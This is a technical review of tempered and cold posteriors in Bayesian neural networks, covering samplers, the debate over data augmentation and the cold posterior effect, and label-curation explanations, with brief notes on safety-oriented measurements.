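# Tempered posteriors in Bayesian deep learning and the safety conclusions drawn from them

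## Posteriors, temperature and how they are sampled

Ordinary training searches for a single setting of a neural network's weights that fits the data. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Bayesian inference gives every setting a probability, which is high if the setting both fits the data and agrees with prior assumptions, and it predicts by averaging over all settings. A number called the temperature controls how sharply the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting weights. Temperature one is ordinary Bayesian inference. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that temperatures well below one gave better predictions, and they named this the cold posterior effect. Safety researchers use still other temperatures when they examine a trained network.

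Take a network that sorts images into classes. For an image $x$ and weights $w$ it computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $p(y \mid x, w)$ that add up to one. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability that the network with those weights gives to all $n$ training labels together:

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = e^{-nL_n(w)}, \qquad L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

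*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) points out that the average training loss $L_n$ is the standard cross-entropy loss. A high likelihood is therefore the same thing as a low training loss.

The prior $p(w)$ states which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Most work uses a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, spell out the consequence: ordinary training with such a penalty looks for the peak of the posterior. The posterior itself follows from Bayes' rule,

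$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},$$

where the denominator is an integral over all possible weights. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a network of any size, which is why the subject needs samplers and approximations.

To classify a new image, a Bayesian network averages the class probabilities over the posterior. In practice this means an average over $S$ sampled settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$:

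$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

This average mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If two sampled networks both give "cat" a probability of one half, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because each network models the label itself as random. If one network puts all its probability on "cat" and the other puts all of it on "dog", the average is again one half, but the uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which model is right. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that more data can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

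### Two forms of tempering

Researchers apply a temperature $T$, or its inverse $\beta = 1/T$, in two different ways. Wenzel and colleagues raise the whole posterior to the power $1/T$:

$$p_T(w) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T} = e^{-U(w)/T}, \qquad U(w) = nL_n(w) - \log p(w).$$

With $T$ below one this is a cold posterior. Baldock and Marzari raise only the likelihood to a power and leave the prior as it is, which gives the likelihood-tempered posterior:

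$$p_\beta(w) \propto p(D \mid w)^{\beta}\, p(w) = e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\, p(w).$$

At $T = 1$ the formulas are the same. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) uses "warm" for temperatures above one.

The formulas have different limits at extreme temperatures. As $T$ falls to zero, the cold posterior concentrates on the weights with the highest posterior probability, which still depend partly on the prior. The likelihood-tempered posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss, and the prior matters only where several settings tie. As $T$ grows without limit, the likelihood-tempered posterior approaches the prior, as if there were no data. Tempering the whole posterior also flattens the prior, so on an unbounded weight space the distribution keeps spreading out and has no proper limit.

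A model with one unknown number, a mean $\mu$ with prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, shows all of this exactly. Suppose ten observations with noise variance 1 have a sample mean of 1. The data contribute a precision (the inverse of variance) of 10, and the prior adds 1. The posterior at $T = 1$ therefore has precision 11, mean $10/11 \approx 0.909$ and variance $1/11 \approx 0.091$.

| Temperature | Whole posterior tempered: mean, variance | Likelihood only tempered: mean, variance |
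|---|---|---|
| $T \to 0$ | 0.909, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $T = 0.1$ | 0.909, 0.0091 | 0.990, 0.0099 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.909, 0.091 | 0.909, 0.091 |
| $T = 10$ | 0.909, 0.909 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $T \to \infty$ | 0.909, no limit | 0, 1 |

At $T = 0.1$ the cold posterior keeps its mean, and its variance shrinks tenfold. The likelihood-tempered posterior narrows almost as much, but it also moves towards the sample mean, because the data now outweigh the prior by a hundred to one. Wenzel and colleagues describe cooling as overcounting the data by a factor of $1/T$ and multiplying the variance of a Gaussian prior by $T$. In this example, a hundred observations with mean 1 and a prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$ give exactly the cold posterior in the table. With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is therefore a likelihood-tempered posterior with a tighter prior, and a finding about one form applies to the other only if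 the prior variance changes too.

Tempering changes the distribution over $\mu$ but not the noise in a new observation. The predictive variance for an eleventh observation is $1 + 0.091$ at $T = 1$ and $1 + 0.0091$ under the cold posterior at $T = 0.1$.

The posterior's temperature is different from two other quantities with the same name. A language model's softmax temperature divides the outputs of one fixed network before the next word is sampled. Post-hoc temperature scaling fits a similar divisor after training so that a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

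### The effective number of examples and the localised posterior

For a given average loss $L_n$, the likelihood-tempered posterior depends on the number of examples $n$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$ only through their product $n\beta$, which is the effective number of examples. With 50,000 training images, $T = 0.1$ gives an effective number of 500,000. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) instead uses $\beta = 1/\log n$, which for the same images gives a temperature of about 10.8 and an effective number of about 4,600.

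Most authors use "inverse temperature" to mean $\beta$, but *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses it to mean $n\beta$. With 50,000 examples, an inverse temperature of 100 in that paper's sense is a $\beta$ of 0.002.

Safety researchers usually want to know about one particular network, the one that training produced, and sampling the full posterior of a large network is out of reach anyway. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian around the trained weights $w^*$:

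$$p(w \mid w^*, \beta, \gamma) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

This is the localised posterior, in which the constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards $w^*$ and $\beta$ multiplies only the loss. It is therefore a likelihood-tempered posterior whose prior favours weights near $w^*$.

How much $\beta$ and $\gamma$ each narrow the localised posterior depends on the curvature of the loss. Along a direction in which the average loss is quadratic with second derivative $h$, the posterior has variance $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 100, a perfectly flat direction has variance 0.01 at any temperature. A slightly curved direction with $h = 0.001$ has variance 0.0096 when $n\beta$ is 4,600, which is hard to distinguish from a flat direction, and 0.0017 when $n\beta$ is 500,000. Colder sampling therefore reveals finer features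 of the loss, which is why Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial".

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if $n\beta$ is too small, the sampler may leave the low-loss basin around $w^*$ for a neighbouring one. The result then no longer describes the network under study. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the field lacks a rigorous understanding of how to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and they note that both are part of the definition of the posterior being analysed. Two measurements at different $\beta$ therefore describe different distributions, and they can disagree without either being wrong.

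### How an average responds to the temperature

Let $\varphi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on one test image, and write $\langle \varphi \rangle_\beta$ for its average over the likelihood-tempered posterior:

$$\langle \varphi \rangle_\beta = \frac{1}{Z(\beta)} \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\, p(w)\, dw, \qquad Z(\beta) = \int e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\, p(w)\, dw.$$

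A small change in $\beta$ acts in two places. Differentiating the exponential inside the first integral brings down a factor $-nL_n(w)$, which contributes $-\langle \varphi \, nL_n \rangle_\beta$. Differentiating $1/Z$ contributes $+\langle \varphi \rangle_\beta \langle nL_n \rangle_\beta$, because the derivative of $\log Z$ is $-\langle nL_n \rangle_\beta$. Together they make a covariance:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\langle \varphi \rangle_\beta = -\Big(\langle \varphi\, nL_n \rangle_\beta - \langle \varphi \rangle_\beta \langle nL_n \rangle_\beta\Big) = -\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\varphi,\, nL_n).$$

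The derivative of a quantity's posterior average with respect to $\beta$ is minus the posterior covariance of that quantity with the total training loss $nL_n$. The same derivation holds for the localised posterior, since the pull towards $w^*$ does not depend on $\beta$. When the whole posterior is tempered, $U$ replaces $nL_n$ in the covariance.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains intuitively why the derivative of the posterior average of $\varphi$ with respect to $\beta$ is given by a covariance with the loss. It treats the posterior as a set of sampled weights. Raising $\beta$ slightly multiplies the importance of each sample by a factor that is smaller where the loss is higher, so probability moves from samples with above-average loss to samples with below-average loss. The average of $\varphi$ therefore falls if $\varphi$ tends to be large where the loss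 is large, and does not change to first order if the two are uncorrelated.

The Gaussian example confirms the formula. Its total loss is $5(\mu - 1)^2$ plus a constant, and the covariance of $\mu$ with this loss at $\beta = 1$ is $10 \times (0.909 - 1) \times 0.091 = -0.083$. So the posterior mean should rise at a rate of 0.083 per unit of $\beta$, and differentiating the exact mean $10\beta/(10\beta + 1)$ gives the same rate. When the whole posterior is tempered, $U$ is symmetric about 0.909, so its covariance with $\mu$ is zero and the mean does not change with $\beta$.

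The identity applies at one temperature at a time. The covariance changes with temperature, so a measurement at one temperature does not by itself predict the measurement at a distant one. For example, extending the slope of 0.083 in a straight line from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 10$ would put the mean at 1.65, but the true value is 0.990.

If $\varphi$ is the total training loss, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Watanabe uses this to prove that the average training loss falls as $\beta$ rises, unless the loss is the same for all weights. In physics, the corresponding variance of the energy determines a material's specific heat, and *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) develops this analogy.

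The argument also works for changes other than temperature. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) treats the general case, in which the sensitivity of a posterior average to a setting of the model equals a covariance that can be estimated from sampler draws. Kreer and colleagues increase the weight of a single training example, and the derivative is minus the covariance of $\varphi$ with the loss on that example. They call this derivative the Bayesian influence function. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, slightly shift the whole data distribution, for instance from general text towards computer code. The derivative is then $-n\beta$ times the covariance of $\varphi$ with the resulting change in loss. They divide by $n\beta$ and call the result a susceptibility, which still depends on $\beta$ because the covariance is taken over the posterior at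 a particular $\beta$.

### Samplers and approximations

Langevin sampling is gradient descent with added noise. The usual version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), computes each gradient on a small random batch of $m$ examples with average loss $L_m$. For the localised posterior, the update in Lau and colleagues is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\, \nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon),$$

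where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The gradient draws the weights towards low loss, the second term draws them back to $w^*$, and the noise $\eta_t$ drives them outwards. With small enough steps, the time that the weights spend in each region approaches the probability of that region. The researcher discards an initial stretch and averages $\varphi$ over the rest. Wenzel and colleagues use a version with momentum in which the temperature scales the noise instead of the gradient. At $T = 0$ the noise vanishes and, with a constant step size and no rescaling of the weights, ordinary gradient descent with momentum remains. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adapts the step size to each weight.

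Finite step sizes introduce error, and according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), SGLD estimates are expected to have a bias that depends on $\epsilon$. This error can be calculated for the Gaussian example. With exact gradients and $\epsilon = 0.01$, Langevin sampling overstates the posterior variance by 3% at $T = 1$ and by 38% at $T = 0.1$. The error is greater at $T = 0.1$ because the step is larger relative to the width of the cold posterior. Comparing temperatures at a fixed step size therefore mixes the effect of temperature with the sampler's error.

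Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle that moves over the loss surface. Each round draws a random momentum, follows the particle for a number of small steps, and compares its total energy at the end with that at the start. The sampler accepts the new weights if the energy has fallen, and accepts them with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$ if it has risen by $\Delta$. Otherwise it keeps the old weights. This test corrects the error from taking finite steps, which plain Langevin sampling leaves in. Every step requires a gradient over the entire training set, which Lau and colleagues call prohibitive at the scale of modern datasets. Baldock and Marzari ran the method on small digit classifiers at up to 112 temperatures in parallel, from 0.01 to 100 in the widest run, and let samplers at neighbouring temperatures swap weights so that the cold ones did not get stuck.

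Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions $q$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The objective to maximise is

$$\big\langle \log p(D \mid w) \big\rangle_q - T \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Many practitioners set the factor in front of the divergence below one because predictions improve. Wenzel and colleagues show that this amounts to tempering the likelihood, and Zhang places ordinary Bayes and its tempered relatives in a single optimisation problem of this kind, with $T$ as the weight on the divergence. The independence assumption has a cost of its own. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a Gaussian posterior, the best independent approximation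 gives each only 19% of its true variance, so a variational posterior can be too narrow at $T = 1$ before anyone cools it.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior. Training finds the peak, and the Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $U$, at that point. Tempering the whole posterior multiplies this covariance by $T$ and leaves the centre unchanged, as in the one-number example. The method needs $U$ to curve upwards in every direction there. Neural networks often have directions in which the training loss does not curve, and in those directions the width comes from the prior alone. Lau and colleagues give the toy loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, whose second derivatives all vanish at the origin although the loss is not flat. Without a prior, a Laplace approximation at that point would have infinite width.

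An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. Wilson and Izmailov, whom Kapoor and colleagues cite, treat ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference because different starting points often lead to different solutions, and the disagreement among the networks stands in for epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble has no temperature setting. Each network ends up near a minimum of the loss, as a sample at very low temperature would, but all the networks get equal weight regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one.

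### What safety researchers measure

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ of Lau and colleagues measures how complex a trained solution $w^*$ is by how fast the volume of low-loss weights around it shrinks. They estimate $\lambda$ from how far the average loss over a posterior localised near $w^*$ exceeds the loss at $w^*$. Chen and Murfet connect this geometry with how a network computes, so it might help show what a model has learned.

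Influence is a covariance over the same kind of posterior, and researchers use it to trace behaviour back to training data. Wang and colleagues applied susceptibilities to a reward model with nine billion weights, a network that scores answers so that the scores can be used to train a language model. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Reweighting the training data according to the susceptibilities raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs in which the style favoured the wrong answer.

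Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of predictions across the posterior. Arbel and colleagues list overconfidence and poor behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among the reasons deep networks are rarely used where errors endanger people. A Bayesian neural network should become less certain far from its training data, by an amount that depends on how wide the posterior is.

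## Experiments on whether cold posteriors predict better

Wenzel and colleagues reported the cold posterior effect in two networks. One was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The other was a CNN-LSTM, a small text classifier trained on IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and sampled with a stochastic-gradient MCMC method, Langevin sampling with momentum and small batches. The step size fell to zero in repeated cycles, and they kept one network at the end of a cycle, when the error from finite steps was smallest. This left 27 networks to average for CIFAR-10 and 7 for IMDB.

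The main measures were the accuracy and cross-entropy (lower is better) of the averaged prediction on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the posterior at $T = 1$ reached 88.2% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.358. Both measures improved clearly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and both were still better at $T = 0.0001$ than at $T = 1$. Ordinary training of the same network reached 92.22% accuracy, well above the posterior at $T = 1$ but below the coldest one. On IMDB, the posterior at $T = 1$ reached 81.95% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.425, again worse than ordinary training, and the best predictions came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

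Wenzel and colleagues show the scores at the best temperatures only as curves. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later ran the same code on CIFAR-10 and reported a gain of 3.7 percentage points from cooling to $T = 0.1$ (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021).

The comparison with ordinary training is less strict than the comparison between temperatures. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training used a penalty on large weights at least a hundred times as strong as the prior implies. On IMDB, it overfitted after about ten passes through the data, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score across all passes. Both choices favour ordinary training, but neither affects the finding that $T < 1$ beat $T = 1$.

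### Checks on the sampler

A faulty sampler could produce the same result, so Wenzel and colleagues tested for several faults. Temperatures below one remained best at every batch size from 32 to 256, so noise from small batches could not explain the effect by itself. The small number of samples could not explain it either, because by extrapolation, averaging infinitely many networks at $T = 1$ would lower the CIFAR-10 cross-entropy only from 0.358 to 0.341. They also compared the sampler's momenta with their known theoretical distribution. The range that should contain 99% of the measurements contained 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on IMDB.

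If the labels really come from the model and prior used for inference, $T = 1$ must predict best on average. Wenzel and colleagues also checked their sampler in this setting. They drew a small network at random from its prior and used it to label random inputs in three classes, with 100 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. They then sampled the posteriors of networks with one to three layers of ten units. $T = 1$ gave the best predictions, both with their own sampler and with the more exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the sampler does not always create a cold posterior effect. But these networks had at most a few hundred weights, and every gradient used all the data, so the result is little evidence about how the sampler behaves with small batches or large networks.

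Wenzel and colleagues also found eight earlier papers that used tempered posteriors, some by accident. Li and colleagues (2016) sampled at $T = 1/\sqrt{n}$ because of a programming mistake. Ruqi Zhang and colleagues (2020) inadvertently used $1/\sqrt{50000}$, about 0.0045, and added a study of tempering when they revised their paper. Heek and Kalchbrenner counted every example five times to allow for data augmentation, which amounts to $T = 1/5$, and Leimkuhler and colleagues used temperatures below 0.001. The other four papers used variational inference and tempered only the likelihood, with reported divergence weights from 0.00001 to 1/2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$. The accidental cases suggest that cold posteriors predict better, because nobody chose those temperatures to improve a score, but they do not replace a direct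 comparison with $T = 1$.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on nearly the same two networks. On CIFAR-10 they ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for 720 in total. Each sample required 70,248 passes over the training data, so the three chains took about 61 million passes, which matches the paper's figure of over 60 million epochs of ordinary training. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For IMDB they kept 1,200 samples from three chains.

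Even with this much computation, nobody can prove that the chains reached the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance within each chain with the variance across all chains, which should match if every chain explores the same distribution. The ratio was below 1.1, close to the ideal value of 1, for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains therefore produced similar predictions in most cases without having explored the same weights.

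At $T = 1$, the sampled posterior reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% for ordinary training and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. None of the three used data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. On IMDB, the posterior at $T = 1$ also beat ordinary training and the ensemble in both accuracy and likelihood.

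Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on IMDB at six temperatures (10, 3, 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03), with one chain of 40 samples at each. $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and the best test likelihood. Two of the six temperatures were in the range that Wenzel and colleagues had found best for the same architecture and dataset. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues ran the sampler only at $T = 1$. Its good score there shows that the posterior can beat ordinary training without cooling, but not that a colder posterior would do worse.

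For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues instead tested the effect of temperature by running Wenzel and colleagues' code. They ran it with and without data augmentation, and with two kinds of normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, whereas filter response normalisation treats each image separately. The table gives accuracy and cross-entropy for the four combinations.

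| Normalisation | Augmentation | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46%, 0.376 | 91.12%, 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47%, 0.434 | 89.63%, 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93%, 0.401 | 85.20%, 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27%, 0.471 | 80.84%, 0.574 |

With either type of normalisation, cooling raised accuracy when the data were augmented, by about four points, and lowered it when they were not, by 1.7 or 3.4 points. The sampler was the same throughout, so augmentation caused the change in direction. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation".

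### What remains in dispute

The two studies differ in more than the sampler:

| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main sampler | Stochastic-gradient MCMC | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on all the data |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 50,000, with augmentation | 40,960, without augmentation |
| Normalisation on CIFAR-10 | Batch | Filter response |
| Prior variance | 1 | 1/5 on CIFAR-10, 1/40 on IMDB |
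| Main sampler run at several temperatures on | CIFAR-10 and IMDB | IMDB |

The experiments consistently show that cooling helps on CIFAR-10 when the network trains on augmented images and the sampler is stochastic-gradient MCMC. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the effect disappears without augmentation. Two of them, Roth and Nowozin, had also worked on the original study. Noci and colleagues warn against reading the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results as proof that the original sampler was at fault, because switching off augmentation removes the effect with that sampler too.

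The IMDB results are harder to reconcile. Neither study augmented the reviews, yet the original study found the best temperature well below $T = 1$, while Izmailov and colleagues found it at $T = 1$. Noci and colleagues take the original result as evidence that augmentation is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. However, when Izmailov and colleagues ran the original IMDB code with its default settings at $T = 1$, it scored 85.5% and 0.35, much better than the published 81.95% and 0.425 and close to the 86.6% and 0.311 they obtained from 80 samples of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Much of the original shortfall at $T = 1$ may therefore come from the details of that run. This makes the original IMDB result weak support for an effect without augmentation, although Noci and colleagues also produced the effect without augmentation in experiments that used artificially curated data or a poor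 prior.

The word "artifact" is also in dispute. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, object that the usual way of augmenting does not define a proper likelihood, so the comparison above changes both whether the network sees altered images and whether the model is a valid Bayesian one. They obtained a valid likelihood by averaging the network's outputs over the altered copies of an image before computing the probability of its label. In one version they fixed a small set of alterations in advance, so they could compute this likelihood exactly. Cold posteriors still predicted better, so an invalid likelihood cannot be the whole reason augmentation matters.

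### What a comparison of temperatures must state

Whether a cold posterior effect appears can depend on the metric. Wenzel and colleagues also ran their CIFAR-10 network without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was best at $T = 0.0193$, with 87.8% against 87.1% at $T = 1$, but cross-entropy was practically the same, at 0.393 and 0.392 respectively. They called the experiment "slightly inconclusive" but held that cold posteriors remained. Izmailov and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that $T = 1$ is nearly optimal. Both descriptions fit the results, because cooling improved accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with four points when augmentation is used.

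The metrics also disagreed in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on IMDB. Accuracy and likelihood were best at $T = 1$, but colder posteriors had a slightly lower calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, *Priors Matter* (2025) compared five temperatures for a Bayesian version of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions, on a set of simplified Atari games. Game scores were higher at lower temperatures. But an agent also uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore, so a higher score does not by itself show that its predictions improved.

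Prior scale matters because cooling the whole posterior also tightens a Gaussian prior. On IMDB, Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1. At $T = 1/40$, which is within their best-performing range, their cold posterior equals an ordinary posterior with prior variance 1/40 and every review counted forty times. Izmailov and colleagues already used roughly this tighter prior at $T = 1$ (their paper gives the variance in the temperature runs as both 1/40 and 1/50). The two studies therefore had different posteriors at $T = 1$, and the second already included part of the effect of cooling in the first.

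Researchers who fix the prior variance may attribute to the temperature a gain that a better prior scale would also have produced. It is unclear how much of the benefit of $T < 1$ this explains. Wenzel and colleagues tried several prior variances on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, and $T < 1$ was best for all of them. Izmailov and colleagues found that predictions at $T = 1$ changed little over a wide range of variances. Neither test varied the prior and the temperature together on IMDB.

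Readers also need to know whether a result used augmentation to judge how useful it is. At $T = 1$ and without augmentation, the most compute-intensive posterior in either study reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with augmentation reached 92.22% in the original study, with a slightly different network and more training images. Removing augmentation makes the Bayesian model easier to interpret, but a practitioner who wants the best classifier would keep it.

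The sampler can matter as much as the temperature. Wenzel and colleagues made their sampling more accurate with repeated cycles of shrinking steps and a separate scaling for each layer of the network. On IMDB at $T = 1$, removing both techniques lowered accuracy from 82% to 50%, which is chance for two classes. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues compared a sampler of this type with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network at $T = 1$. The sampler reached 87.5% accuracy and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 89.6%. The two methods chose the same class for 91% of test images, compared with 94% for separate chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

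Cruder approximations to the posterior differ more in whether cooling helps. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven of them on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Mean-field variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. The effect was weak or absent for methods that train a group of networks together and push their weights apart, and somewhat clearer for methods that push their predictions apart instead. Replacing the Gaussian prior with any of three heavier-tailed families made little difference, but the experiments did not vary the scale of each prior. Cheng and colleagues did limited tuning and selected their settings by accuracy, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. Earlier work found that removing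 augmentation eliminated the benefit of cooling for stochastic-gradient MCMC on CIFAR-10. These results still show that the finding does not extend to mean-field variational inference.

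## Faults in the likelihood and prior that cooling corrects

If cooling improves a model's predictions, the likelihood may misrepresent how the labels arose, or the prior may misrepresent which weights are plausible. Researchers have proposed four such faults: benchmark builders discard ambiguous images, the likelihood allows for too much randomness in the labels, data augmentation weakens the likelihood, and Gaussian priors favour poor functions. Lowering the temperature would correct for each of these.

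### Curated labels

The student labellers of CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. Aitchison (2020) argues in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that the usual likelihood ignores this selection.

The argument rests on a simplified model of curation. $S$ people label each image independently, each choosing class $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, and the dataset keeps the image only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose $y$ is

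$$p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

This is the likelihood of a single label raised to the power $S$, as in a likelihood-tempered posterior with $\beta = S$. An ordinary likelihood includes only one of the $S$ labels, and a temperature of $1/S$ accounts for the rest.

Selection also makes the surviving labels more certain. Dividing by the total probability of agreement gives the probability of a label once the labellers have agreed:

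$$p(y \mid \text{agreement}, x, w) = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^S}{\sum_{c} p(c \mid x, w)^S}.$$

Suppose three labellers each decide independently whether an image shows a cat or a dog, and each says "cat" with probability 0.9. All three say "cat" with probability 0.729 and "dog" with probability 0.001. If they keep only the images they all agree on, they discard 27% of images like this one, and a kept image is labelled "cat" with probability $0.729/0.730 = 0.9986$.

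This ratio describes the labels in a curated test set, but it is the wrong likelihood for learning the weights. An image's presence in the dataset is also evidence, because people agree on images far from the boundary between classes. The joint probability that an image is kept and has label $y$ is proportional to $p^S$, not to the ratio. The discarded images should contribute too, but researchers do not have them, which is one reason Aitchison expects the best temperature to equal $1/S$ only roughly.

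In simulations, Aitchison drew data from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and curated them according to the model above. When training ignored the curation, the best temperature stayed near one if the test took the discarded inputs into account. It fell as $S$ rose only when the test data had gone through the same selection. Noci and colleagues found the same pattern in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, using a trained network in place of the labellers. Cooling helped when they curated both the training and test images, but not when they curated only the training images. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore comes from curating the test set, where a probability of 0.9986 scores better than 0.9.

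The most direct test on real data used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. Aitchison compared 12,500 galaxies drawn at random with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, with the same class balance in both sets. Each set supplied 2,500 training images. Cooling changed the test error and the test log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set, but by only about 20% on the random set. Since the network and sampler were the same, this is good evidence that selecting clear cases strengthens the effect of cooling. Both runs used randomly rotated images, so augmentation may explain some of the gain on the random set.

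Aitchison also tried restoring the missing labels. Aitchison trained on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and tested on the original training set. Cooling helped greatly when each image had one label and much less when each had all 50. However, using 50 labels also makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which Aitchison acknowledges is very similar to tempering.

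Noci and colleagues separated the two explanations. They kept a single label per image, gave 90% of its weight to the recorded class, spread the rest over all classes, and multiplied the log-likelihood by 50. This also removed the benefit of cooling. In another run, using ten human labels per image removed it, but using five or fewer did not. The likelihood was evidently too weak, but the number of labellers did not determine how strong it should be. Both studies also augmented the images, which can weaken the likelihood for a different reason.

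Aitchison added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels. As the errors became more common, the benefit of cooling shrank and then reversed. Aitchison takes this as evidence that the prior is not at fault, since label noise should matter little if it were. The result fits the curation account, but it would also occur if the likelihood assumed more label noise than the clean dataset contains.

Curation alone does not explain the original CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, yet the cold posterior effect disappears on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and Noci and colleagues found the same on SVHN. They also note that real curators tolerate some disagreement among labelers, which should make the effect weaker than in Aitchison's model. Aitchison also expects several causes and warns that a need for very strong tempering may indicate a problem with the inference or the prior.

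### Too much assumed label noise

In regression, a researcher states the assumed noise as a variance. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, showed how a wrong assumption changes the best temperature. They generated 100 points from a Gaussian process with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then computed the posterior with the correct prior over functions and three assumed noise levels. The best temperature was below one when the assumed standard deviation was 1, exactly one when it was the true 0.1, and above one when it was 0.01.

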